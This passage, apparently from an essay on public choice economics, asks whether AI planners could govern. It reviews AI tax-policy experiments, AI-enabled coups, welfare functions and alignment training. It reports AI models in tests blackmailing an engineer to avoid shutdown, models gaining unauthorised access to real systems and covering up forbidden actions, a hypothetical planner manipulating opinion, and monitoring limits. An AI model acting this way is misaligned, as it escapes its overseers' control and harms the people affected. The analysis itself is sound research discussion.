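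It would also preserve any mistake in the constitution. Suppose the constitution mistakenly fixes the inflation target at 3 per cent. People expect 3 per cent, output stays normal, and the loss is 17 every year, compared with 12 for a planner that cannot commit. If the target will be either correct or wrong in this way, fixing it is worthwhile when the chance of the mistake is below about 44 per cent. If the mistaken target were 5 per cent, the chance would have to be below 16 per cent. Patell and Guest warn that researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as necessary for preventing accidents, and that a method for making good principles permanent could also make bad ones permanent.

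Kydland and Prescott suggested a compromise in which Congress would write the policy rules and any change would take effect only after two years. If wage agreements last a year, nobody could use such a change to surprise workers, so the temptation to inflate would disappear. Congress could still correct the mistaken 3 per cent target, at an extra loss of 9 in each of the two years it had to wait. Developers could apply the same delay to an AI planner by announcing any retraining two years ahead.

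A delay works less well for taxes on capital, because a factory that lasts 30 years will still be there when the new tax arrives. The delay would also be dangerous if the planner began to do serious harm that nobody had expected. Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, but then someone must have the power to declare one, and investors would have to consider whether that person might call a tax revenue shortage an emergency.

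## Comparing imperfect governments, markets and AI systems

A planner that breaks its promises may still govern better than a parliament that serves lobbies, and a market that invests too little in research may still do better than the agency that would replace it. Judging either case requires studying both institutions. For this reason, Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, objected to what economists now call the nirvana fallacy. He wanted economists to compare institutions that could exist, instead of finding that the market falls short of an ideal and calling on the government to close the gap.

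### Three fallacies in one argument

Demsetz mainly criticized a 1962 article in which Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention, so the government, or some other body that does not seek profit, should pay for research. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) describes the three fallacies that Demsetz found in this argument.

An economist commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy by assuming, without examining it, that the alternative to a flawed institution works well. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. Arrow explained why markets underfund research but did not study how a government would fund it. A government might, for example, favour laboratories in the districts of powerful legislators. Arrow did discuss some problems with government funding near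 the end of his article, but Demsetz pointed out that these problems did not change Arrow's verdict on the market.

The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat an improvement as if it cost nothing. Arrow observed that there were no markets for many contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to others. Demsetz answered that such contracts are expensive to create. If shifting an inventor's risk to an insurer would bring a gain of 10, but writing and selling the contract would cost 12, society is better off without the contract. Demsetz wrote in another 1969 paper, which DBx quotes, that removing every imperfection is efficient only if doing so costs nothing.

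Demsetz called the last one the "people could be different" fallacy. Insured people tend to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Arrow counted this as a market failure. Demsetz replied that carelessness is one of the costs of insurance. Nobody calls mining inefficient when companies leave behind iron ore that costs too much to dig up. He also expected officials to dislike risk as much as anyone. He thought politicians held back improvements to the postal service because laying off postal workers might lose them votes.

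Arrow could still have been right about research. If a public agency could insure the inventor at a cost of 6 instead of 12, it would produce a gain of 4 that the market had not produced. But Arrow would have had to find out the agency's costs.

### What counts as feasible

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase had already urged economists to compare the total effects of alternative arrangements, and in 1964 he described the choice as one between arrangements that are all more or less failures. Oliver Williamson later turned the idea into a test, proposing that an existing arrangement is inefficient only if someone can describe a feasible alternative and implement it with an expected net gain. The net gain must account for the cost of the change, so a reform that adds 200 a year but costs 1,000 to introduce passes only if it will last more than five years.

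Economists can excuse almost any arrangement by saying that no better alternative is feasible. In 1991 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made an objection that also applies to Wittman's defence of democracy. If economists treat every obstacle to change as a real cost, he argued, whatever exists looks efficient. George Stigler came close to this position in 1992, when he defended the American sugar programme as efficient because it had survived for decades. Williamson called his test a presumption that critics could rebut, for example by showing that the obstacles to reform were unfair. That exception is sensible, but it means that economists must judge what is fair before they can apply the test.

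The feasible options also change over time. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, four years after Demsetz's article, and gave traders new ways to pass on risk. Its earlier absence did not prove that such a market was not worth having.

Critics of government sometimes idealise markets. The Fraser Institute calls the missing contracts in Arrow's example "a market success", because markets eliminate goods that cost more than they are worth. But it treats the mere existence of rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient. If survival is a sign of efficiency in markets, the subsidies should be presumed efficient too. Demsetz himself did not claim that markets are always better.

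### The same mistakes about AI

In Buchanan's example, a majority of voters would set the wrong pollution tax. The argument that an AI planner could calculate the right one assumes that the planner has the right objective, accurate data and nobody trying to influence it, so it compares a real legislature with an ideal planner.

A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing the errors of actual AI systems with a democracy of well-informed citizens and public-spirited representatives. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, come close to this when they write that an automation tool must be nearly flawless almost all the time to be useful. Human experts do not meet that standard either, and a tool that replaces a surgeon only has to be better or cheaper than the surgeon.

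Suppose an AI planner would set the pollution tax correctly but would shut down the whole industry by mistake once a decade. The legislature would never do that, but it sets the tax too high every year, which costs society 200 a year, or 2,000 over the decade. If someone corrects the planner's mistake after one year, it costs 1,800, so the planner does slightly better than the legislature. If the correction takes two years, the cost is 3,600 and the planner does much worse. The choice between them therefore depends on both how often the planner is wrong and how quickly people can overrule it.

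### Experiments with AI policy-setters

Researchers have tested AI planners mostly on simulated people. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) describes an early experiment in which four or ten simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. An AI planner set the income tax rates for each of ten years and divided the revenue equally. Like Mirrlees's planner, it could not observe the workers' skills. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error.

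The researchers compared the planner's taxes with a formula by Emmanuel Saez, which calculates rates from the distribution of income and how strongly incomes respond to tax. With four workers, the planner improved a weighted sum of utilities by 8 per cent and the product of equality and productivity by 12 per cent. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The planner achieved this even though high earners learned to avoid tax by moving income between years.

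The researchers chose both objectives, and their choice affected which policies looked good. Saez's taxes always beat a version of the American federal schedule on the first objective, but often lost to it on the second. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready to be used as real policy. In an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent in simulation, but with human participants it did only about as well as Saez's formula on that measure, though better on the weighted sum.

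In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested an approach they called Democratic AI. People in small groups started with unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. An AI system learned a rule for dividing the proceeds that would win the players' votes. This rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised people who contributed little, and won a majority against rules that humans had designed. The players voted on the rules, but the researchers had chosen winning votes as the system's goal.

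Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model for both the planner and the citizens. They simulated 100 workers, with earning abilities and backgrounds based on American census data, and a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, decided how long each would work. The planner's taxes raised the welfare score by 93 per cent compared with the federal schedule. A schedule based on Saez's approach, found by searching near the planner's solution, raised it by 114 per cent. The researchers write in their abstract that the planner improved on Saez's solutions, but Saez's schedule did better in both of their detailed comparisons.

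Karten and colleagues also chose the welfare score, which divides each worker's utility by that worker's income before tax. This gives more weight to the poor, but it can reward a planner for making people worse off. A worker who earns 50 and has a utility of 100 adds 2 to the score. If a new tax leads that worker to earn only 25, and utility falls to 80, the worker adds 3.2. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiment, so this planner does not seem to have exploited the flaw, but a more capable one might.

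In another run, three simulated workers elected the planner each year. Two of them kept electing each other and left the third with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) describes a language-model planner that tests taxes in a simulated economy before choosing them. Simulated GDP for 2025 was higher than when a language model chose taxes without testing them first, by 10.29 per cent in an epidemic and 8.89 per cent without one. The simulator's forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures, but it was worse at predicting sudden turning points. The researchers chose GDP as the goal, and in Buchanan's example a planner that maximised only output would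 not tax pollution at all.

These results also depend on whether the simulated citizens behave like people. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, gave 20 of 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese town a gift of 5,000 rupees. The recipients spent 3 to 4 per cent of it over the next 13 simulated days, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. Part of the gap may arise because studies of people usually follow them for months. When tourism in the simulated town increased twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages and prices hardly changed.

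If people spend 35 per cent of any extra income, and their spending becomes income for others, a gift of 100 leads to about 54 of total spending, compared with about 4 if they spend only 4 per cent. A planner that practised on these agents might conclude that sending people money in a recession is almost useless. Replacing the language model behind the agents also changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so the planner's advice could depend on which model simulated the citizens.

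### Four arrangements under the same tests

AI systems could advise elected governments instead of holding authority as planners. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this that lets policymakers intervene in a simulation of many people and compare the results.

In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposed that AI agents could bargain on behalf of individuals. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Coase had argued that polluters and their neighbours could settle disputes privately if the costs of bargaining were low, and Krier thinks AI agents could make them low. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel lorries for using its street. Each lorry's agent would then pay or choose another route.

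The table compares these three arrangements with present institutions.

| | AI planner with authority | AI advice to elected governments | AI agents bargaining for individuals | Present institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Whatever its training gave it | Politicians' own | Users' own, if agents are loyal | Politicians' and officials' own |
| Knowledge | Plenty of data, but people gain by misleading it | Similar data, if politicians listen | Detailed knowledge of each user | Scattered and slow to collect |
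| Capture | One very valuable target | Politicians and the advice they get | Agents' providers and the rules of bargaining | Many targets, some open to public view |
| Commitment | Strong only if nobody can retrain it | No stronger than the government's | Contracts that courts enforce | Laws and independent bodies |
| Correction of errors | Depends on who can overrule it | Voters, courts and politicians can reject it | Users can switch agents; shared rules are harder to change | Elections and courts, often slowly |

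Advice can help when bad policy comes from ignorance, as when the environment minister overestimated the damage from pollution. It would not change the vote in Buchanan's model, because those voters already knew what each tax would do. An AI planner with the authority to overrule that majority could also overrule one that was right. Whether training can give it good enough motives for such power is a separate question.

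Krier's agents might reach the bargain between sufferers and buyers that Buchanan thought politics would block. But easy communication does not make everyone willing to pay. Suppose 1,000 sufferers would each gain 0.4 if they each paid 0.3. Anyone whose agent claimed not to mind the smoke would save 0.3 and still get cleaner air. The agents could agree to pay only if everyone else did, but each would then have a reason to hold out for a smaller share of the payment.

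Krier proposes a solution to a similar problem, in which homeowners demand absurd prices before they let a developer build. Each homeowner would privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the answers into one offer to the developer. He argues that honesty would be the best strategy because everyone would get the same price. But suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the software sets everyone's price at the highest amount stated. If all three are honest, the developer would pay 90 in total. If the developer is willing to pay up to 150, the third owner can claim 45 and raise everyone's payment to 45. Fixing the price in advance would remove this temptation, but the third owner would refuse a price of 25, even if the developer were willing to pay 75 in total for land that the owners value at 60.

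Krier also proposes taxing owners on the prices they claim and publicly funding agents for people who cannot afford one. He accepts that someone must first decide whether people have a right to pollute or a right to clean air, and leaves that choice to democratic politics. The state would also enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic harm. So his system relies on present institutions, which he describes as captured and dysfunctional, though he hopes agents will improve them. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* supports making cooperation easier but objects to Krier's focus on personal agents and to waiting for more advanced AI, because people could build other tools for cooperation now.

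For now, the case for advice is the strongest of the three new arrangements. The experiments suggest that AI planners can find good taxes for simple economies, but none gave a planner lasting power over people who could lobby its developers. A government can compare several systems' advice and reject all of it, as long as it keeps enough expertise to tell when the advice is wrong. Agents that bargain over parking or noise would also be fairly safe to try, because people could easily reverse the results.

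### Should governments steer AI towards workers?

A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is in practice to compare imperfect markets with imperfect governments. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In one of their examples, a tool that helped trained aircraft mechanics diagnose difficult faults would make their training more valuable, while a tool that guided an untrained person through every step would make it less valuable. Of the five kinds of technology they describe, only the kind that creates new tasks for people is clearly pro-worker.

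Gans replied in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that this definition contradicts itself, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets more people do skilled work expands their abilities but may lower the pay of those who already had the skill. Universal education did the same to people who could already read, yet hardly anyone would call it bad for workers. This is a good objection to the definition, though a policy could still aim to raise workers' total income.

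Gans also argued that economists should start by identifying a market failure, as they did with pollution, and that most of the proposed policies have no obvious connection to one. The abstract of the working paper *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that market failures "may lead to underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, while the version that the Hamilton Project published states that they do.

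Acemoglu and colleagues describe one plausible market failure. Suppose workers produce 100 for a firm that pays them 40, although they could earn only 25 elsewhere. If machines could produce 70 after covering their own costs, shareholders would replace the workers to keep 70 instead of 60. But the workers would produce only 25 in their new jobs, so total output would fall from 100 to 95. A subsidy of 15 for keeping the workers would correct this, because the firm would then automate only if machines could produce more than 75 after costs.

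The right subsidy equals the gap between the workers' pay and what they could earn elsewhere. Officials would have to learn the size of this gap for every firm from managers and workers, who would both gain by exaggerating it. None of the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose does this directly. One would tax hiring and investment in machines or software equally. This would remove a different bias towards automation without requiring officials to predict any invention's effects. Others would promote useful tools through grants and government purchases, which requires more judgement. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that federal incentives helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10 per cent to nearly all within a decade. This is evidence that the government can change what hospitals buy, but it is harder to know whether it would choose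 the right AI tools.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the government lacks the expertise this would take, and suggest a new federal AI division to advise its agencies. They also doubt that American politics would tolerate the failure of many publicly funded firms. So they recognize that government is imperfect but, like Arrow, do not change their conclusion much in response.

In a public statement in July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). In its last line, they called for institutions to steer AI towards complementing people. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, replied that inventors cannot predict whether their inventions will replace workers, and asked who would do the steering. He suggested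 that doing nothing might be best, because employment rates among Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

Demsetz would have asked Smith's question about who would steer. But Smith also compared steering with the collectivisation of farms and Mao's backyard production, which are poor evidence about the effects of a change in payroll tax. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) argues that private firms are better placed than government planners to pick useful technologies. Firms are probably better at finding profitable technologies, but the firm in the example above increased its profit by reducing total output.

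For some of the nine policies, political opposition is a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues would loosen licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with AI tools could do more of the work now reserved for doctors. Officials could judge this change partly by comparing places that already have looser rules with places that don't. But the American Medical Association has resisted such changes for decades, and its members would have more to lose once AI helped nurse practitioners compete with them.

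## Whether an aligned AI planner would meet the assumption

Public choice theorists accepted the arithmetic behind a pollution tax of 20 but doubted that anyone in power would set it. In Buchanan's example a majority chose 40 because it suited them, and the well-meaning environment minister chose 40 by mistake. An AI planner would own no factory, need no votes and have no relatives to give jobs to, and it could process far more data than a ministry. If developers could also train it to care about everyone's welfare, they could build a government that fits the social planner model. It would set the tax at 20, and society would gain the 200 lost under the majority's choice.

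The case for an AI planner, unlike the older case for enlightened rulers, does not depend on finding a good person and keeping them good. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that economists who study delegation usually take everyone's goals as given and look for the pay and penalties that will make one person serve another, whereas AI developers try to choose the system's goals. Brennan and Buchanan designed a tax constitution for a selfish ruler because they had no way to make an unselfish one. If AI developers can make one, much of that constitution would only hinder it.

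Few writers defend this argument outright. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) comes close by suggesting that an autonomous government, "provided that it is verifiably aligned", could use vast amounts of data to find the best tax rates and public spending. The paper argues that citizens would not trust a politician with hidden motives and no record, and would have the same reasons to distrust an AI policymaker whose objective nobody had verified beforehand, because one bad action could outweigh all the benefits. It therefore looks for "probably approximately aligned" policies, which are very likely to come close to the best achievable social welfare. It finds a condition under which such policies exist, but accepts that the condition is hard to meet in practice.

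*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against the ideal of a single powerful AI system that works out what everyone wants, estimates a social welfare function from this and maximises it. In the paper's description, such a system might be "the ideal utilitarian central planner", which welfare economists "could only dream of".

### Whose goals the AI serves

Korinek and Balwit distinguish between direct and social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, the operator of a social network trains a system to keep users engaged and continues to use it after learning that it is making politics more polarised. The system does what its operator wants but harms other people, as pollution from a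 factory does.

The two kinds of alignment would coincide if society had a complete ranking of all the choices the system might face, and if society built and controlled the system. Korinek and Balwit present this as an unreachable ideal. A real AI planner has to take its goals from a more definite source, such as a president, a written welfare function, or the public's changing judgement.

### An AI loyal to a president

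An AI planner aligned with a president has the president's motives, so what public choice theorists wrote about rulers still applies. Citizens might still gain something from its loyalty, because in Niskanen's model a bureau wins an oversized budget by hiding its costs, and AI systems loyal to the elected government would report those costs.

But officials who are free to deceive their superiors are also free to refuse them. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59 per cent. These figures are rough because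 real officials watch each other before deciding, but a ruler who needs fewer people still faces a lower risk of refusal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They wrote that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. They worried about systems openly loyal to one leader and about secret loyalties that someone could train into a system before a government or army adopted it.

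The same change would affect ordinary administration. Freestone, in *The perennial alignment problem*, notes that one East German in 63 informed for the Stasi, the secret police. Paying these informants gave many people a stake in the regime, but it was expensive, and any of them could have warned a neighbour. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, similarly warn that automating decisions now left to officials' discretion could push a free country towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain.

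It is also uncertain whether the president would be in charge. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which a government agency builds the first superintelligent AI and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The post argues that whoever controls such a system could defeat all opposition, even if the system is perfectly aligned with its controller's wishes and the country was a democracy the day before.

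Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. A model that refused 99 times in 100 would be a better safeguard than the 20 officials, who let the order through 12 per cent of the time. However, 20 copies of one model would not judge the order independently, because a wording that persuades one copy that the order is lawful will persuade them all. A president can also test different wordings in private. If each has an independent one in 100 chance of working, a president who tries 100 of them will succeed about 63 per cent of the time. An army officer who received the same illegal order in 100 versions would realise that the president was looking for a wording that worked. An AI system would too if it kept a record of the earlier attempts, which is a good reason not to let a president erase its memory.

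### An AI loyal to a written welfare function

An AI planner that takes its instructions from a text instead of a president would not help anyone stage a coup unless those instructions included doing so. There is some evidence that such a text can influence what a model values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. Whoever writes the text therefore has power over the planner, so lobbies would fight over what goes into it.

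People may later reject a welfare function that they all once accepted. Korinek and Balwit consider a perfect altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf. If society's preferences change but the altruist's idea of them does not, the supposed altruist "would become a dictator". A planner with a fixed welfare function has the same problem. Suppose citizens choose equal weights, and the planner gives each of two people 7.5 of the 15 units. Later everyone agrees that the first person, who has become disabled, should have twice the weight of the second. By their new standard the best split is 12 and 3, but the planner keeps splitting the units equally because it still follows the welfare function they originally approved.

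Welfare functions can also leave out things that people care about. Most score only outcomes, so a planner that followed one would lie about a vaccine's side effects if the lie saved one more life than the truth. The people who wrote the function might not notice the omission until the planner lied.

### An AI loyal to public judgement as it changes

The remaining possibility is an AI planner that keeps asking what people want. Since their preferences may not add up to a single ranking, Korinek and Balwit propose a more modest standard, under which an AI system is socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking that society generally agrees on. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla would all rather have a hospital, a school or a park than an empty site. A planner would fail the standard only if it left the site empty. The standard rules out many terrible policies, but it doesn't help with most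 of what parliaments argue about. Korinek and Balwit add that large groups usually agree on less than small ones, so the planner of a country would have fewer clear instructions than the planner of a town.

A planner that follows public opinion also has a reason to change it. Suppose most of the town wants a new hospital, which would cost 100. The planner could instead spend 5 on a campaign to persuade people that the old one is good enough. If developers reward the planner for closing the gap between what people want and what they have, the campaign earns it the same reward as the hospital would, for less money.

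Developers could tell the planner to satisfy the wishes people had before it began to influence them, but that would again treat public judgement as fixed. They could instead tell it to satisfy the wishes people would have if they knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that this helps when people are wrong about the facts, such as how many patients the old hospital can treat. But people also change their values because they have adopted a new way of life or adapted to a bad one, and the paper sees no obvious way to decide which of these changes a planner should respect. Elected politicians also try to change people's minds, but unlike a planner without rivals, they have opponents who answer them in public.

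### What alignment supplies

If developers solved these problems and aligned a planner with society's goals, as far as society has any, the planner would have the good motives that the social planner model assumes. The other assumptions are harder to meet. More computing power would help the planner use the information it has, but people would still gain by hiding facts from it, even if its motives were good. Alignment also does not produce an agreed objective, because developers need one before they can align a planner with it.

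As the inflation example showed, a planner with good motives may still break its promises. Even a planner trained to keep them would need the public to believe that nobody would retrain it. If the planner refused every bribe, lobbyists would try to influence policy through its developers and the people who supply its data.

### How reliably developers can train values

Even the assumption about motives depends on training that developers do not fully understand. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do wrong in a similar situation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22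 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. This matters for a planner because nobody can write an example for every decision a government will face. Kutasov and colleagues infer that models learn more from the reasons for good conduct than from the conduct alone.

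They also found signs that such values can be shallow. One older model behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A government that gave its planner a new name and role might get a planner with a different character. Kutasov and colleagues write that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that aligning superintelligent models is still an unsolved problem.

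In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside AI models, gives a less hopeful picture of newer models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's account is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, but developers cannot yet count on that happening.

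In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during tests of their hacking skills. A faulty test environment had left them connected to the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the company's own security, but also to motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models' two faults are less like greed than like those of the dedicated official who believes in the service and wants a bigger budget for it. An AI planner with no private interests could still talk itself into a bad policy by trying too hard to meet a target.

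Known alignment failures may be fairly easy to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on all ten, also worked on larger models, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents needed a benchmark for each failure, and nobody has one for a planner that slightly skews its forecasts to make its favourite policy look good.

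Testing has limits even where a benchmark exists. If a planner passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A planner making 10,000 decisions a year could then fail up to about 30 times a year. These figures assume that the tests resemble the decisions the planner would make.

A fair assessment weighs these doubts against the motives of human rulers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after knowing more and thinking longer with what a typical person would want on the same terms. Hubinger called the choice close and would "probably pick Claude", but remained very worried about the alignment of future systems. Comparison with a typical person may be a generous standard for a chatbot, but it is too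 low for a ruler with no opposition.

### Whether to treat an AI planner as a knave

Behavioural symmetry requires economists to assume that people have the same motives wherever they work, but not that an AI system has human motives. But Brennan and Buchanan also held that anyone who thinks holding office makes people more public-spirited has to show it, and developers who say their system is better motivated than a minister have to show that too.

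Hume recommended designing constitutions as if everyone in office were a knave. One of his reasons was that politicians' parties excuse their bad behaviour, which applies poorly to AI systems because they have no party. He also argued that knaves can control an assembly if they hold a majority, and this applies better to AI systems than to people. In an assembly of 100 people, 51 knaves may be enough to take control, but if copies of one model ran the government, probably either all of them or none would be knaves.

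A planner that stays in power also replaces many small risks with one large one. Suppose ten human rulers in succession each have a one in ten chance of being a knave, and a knave does harm H in one term. The expected harm over the ten terms is H. An AI planner that rules for all ten terms, with the same chance of being a knave, would also do expected harm of H if a knave's harm were the same each term. But a lasting ruler has time to dismantle the checks on its power, so the harm may grow faster. If total harm grows with the square of the time in office, a bad planner would do 100H, and the expected harm is 10H. The planner would then have to be ten times less likely than a human ruler to be a knave for the expected harm to be equal.

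Freestone reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. People look for rulers, "human or machine", with the right values, and sometimes find one. When they do not, they need a way to control the ruler, and Freestone fears that AI is taking away the means of control they have had.

As with human rulers, the knave principle works best as advice on checks, so developers should design the audits and the off switch to work even if training has failed. Such checks could in some ways be better than those on human officials, because researchers can put an AI model through thousands of simulated temptations and are learning to inspect its internal workings, neither of which is possible with a future minister. But Lindsey expects that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that inspecting their internal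 workings will have to make up for it.

Frey's worry that rules for knaves drive out good motives may also apply to AI. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models learned to expect bad behaviour from AI partly from science fiction, and they found that stories about admirable AI systems helped. A model that read everywhere that its makers took it for a knave might come to act like one. This is speculative and would be a poor reason to give up audits, but it may be a reason to explain them.

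### Agreement and results

Buchanan would still have objected to an AI planner that overcame all these difficulties and maximised the best possible social welfare function. He saw politics as a way for people to reach terms they could all accept, not as a way for an outsider to maximise social welfare.

In a copyright example adapted from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a thousand readers would each gain 2 if an AI model could reproduce an author's short stories, and the author would lose 500. The total would rise by 1,500, so the planner allows it. If the author has a veto, the readers have to pay between 500 and 2,000 for permission. Readers may get the stories either way, but under the veto they must negotiate with the author, whose loss the planner would just subtract from the total. The paper argues for basing AI alignment on norms that people with different values could agree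 to, with different norms for different AI systems.

One reply is that results matter more than how people reach them. If dirty air kills 1,000 people a year and bargaining in parliament delays a remedy by two years, 2,000 people die because of the delay. Buchanan's followers can answer that only the agreement of the people affected can show that a policy is worth what they give up for it. This argument is more convincing for parks than for deaths, because a planner can count deaths without asking anybody. But few government decisions are this clear, and where people disagree about what counts as a good result, an appeal to results cannot settle who should decide.

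People might also agree, unanimously and in advance, to let an AI planner govern them. Buchanan would have little reason to object at first. But their children will not have agreed, and some of the people who did may change their minds, so the agreement is worth much more if people can withdraw from it.

### Voting out an AI government

The economist Pierre Lemieux made this difficulty his main objection in an October 2024 article on EconLog. He found it easy to imagine that an AI government would be more efficient than present ones, for instance at controlling its budget. He also conceded that a single voter has no influence over the state today, and that citizens might be able to train the AI at the start and unplug it at the end. But he thought an AI government could hardly reproduce the main advantage of a working democracy, the chance of "throwing out the rascals" when they harm a large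 majority. He also relied on the view that AI was less intelligent than a cat, which is less plausible now, but his main objection gets stronger as AI improves.

Elections serve several purposes, and an AI planner would not need all of them. The threat of losing office makes selfish politicians behave better, as it did with Brazilian mayors, but a planner that does not care about holding office does not need that threat. Elections also remove politicians who are sincerely wrong, and a planner with a flaw in its training would have to be removed for the same reason, even if it meant well and had never lied.

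Switching off an AI planner is a crude substitute for voting out a government. Voters can replace a governing party with little disruption because the civil servants who pay pensions stay in their jobs. Suppose changing the party in power causes 10 units of disruption, while switching off an AI planner causes 200 because hardly anyone else still knows how to run the tax system. If either government does 30 units of avoidable harm a year and voters look four years ahead, they will accept 10 units of disruption to prevent 120 units of harm, but not 200. They therefore keep the planner, and they become less likely to remove it as more officials retire.

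Someone must also have the power to shut the planner down. If the president has it, an AI planner that might have restrained the president can no longer do so. If the planner may refuse to be shut down, it has to distinguish a genuine vote from an order by a faction that has seized the shutdown power. If it mistakes a genuine vote for such an order, citizens are left with a ruler they have rejected.

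A partial answer to Lemieux would be to have each party offer its own planner, with a published objective, and hold an election every four years. Voters could then vote out the planner along with the party. But parties would still have to win over the groups that preferred a pollution tax of 40, and one party would surely offer a planner that set it.

### Delegating narrow tasks

A more modest proposal is to give AI systems particular tasks and let elected governments choose the goals. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, consider AI systems that adjust taxes to reduce economic inequality, and conclude that such a system is possible. They see a democratic benefit in it, because a government must state a goal precisely before giving it to a machine, and the public can then debate that goal.

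The surgeon and the clerk from the optimal tax example show why that debate would be useful. Under the best schedule for redistribution, the surgeon kept £120,000 and the clerk £80,000. If parliament asked only for the smallest possible gap, the AI could leave the surgeon so little reward for extra work that the surgeon earned £50,000, the same as the clerk. The gap would vanish, but the clerk would be £30,000 worse off. Members of parliament who saw this schedule before voting on it would realise they had asked for the wrong thing, but an AI planner with full authority would already have put the schedule into effect.

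Narrow tasks also suit what developers can do now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a single numerical score is a reasonable guide for a system with a limited job, where people can roughly agree how to weigh competing aims and a badly chosen score does limited damage. Because near-optimal policies are hard to guarantee, *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* similarly proposes a fallback method for blocking an AI system's destructive actions, which requires much less than finding the best ones.

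This kind of delegation removes most of the AI planner's appeal. Parliament could still reject a pollution tax of 20 and vote for 40. The AI would improve policy mainly where politicians want a good result but do not know how to get it.

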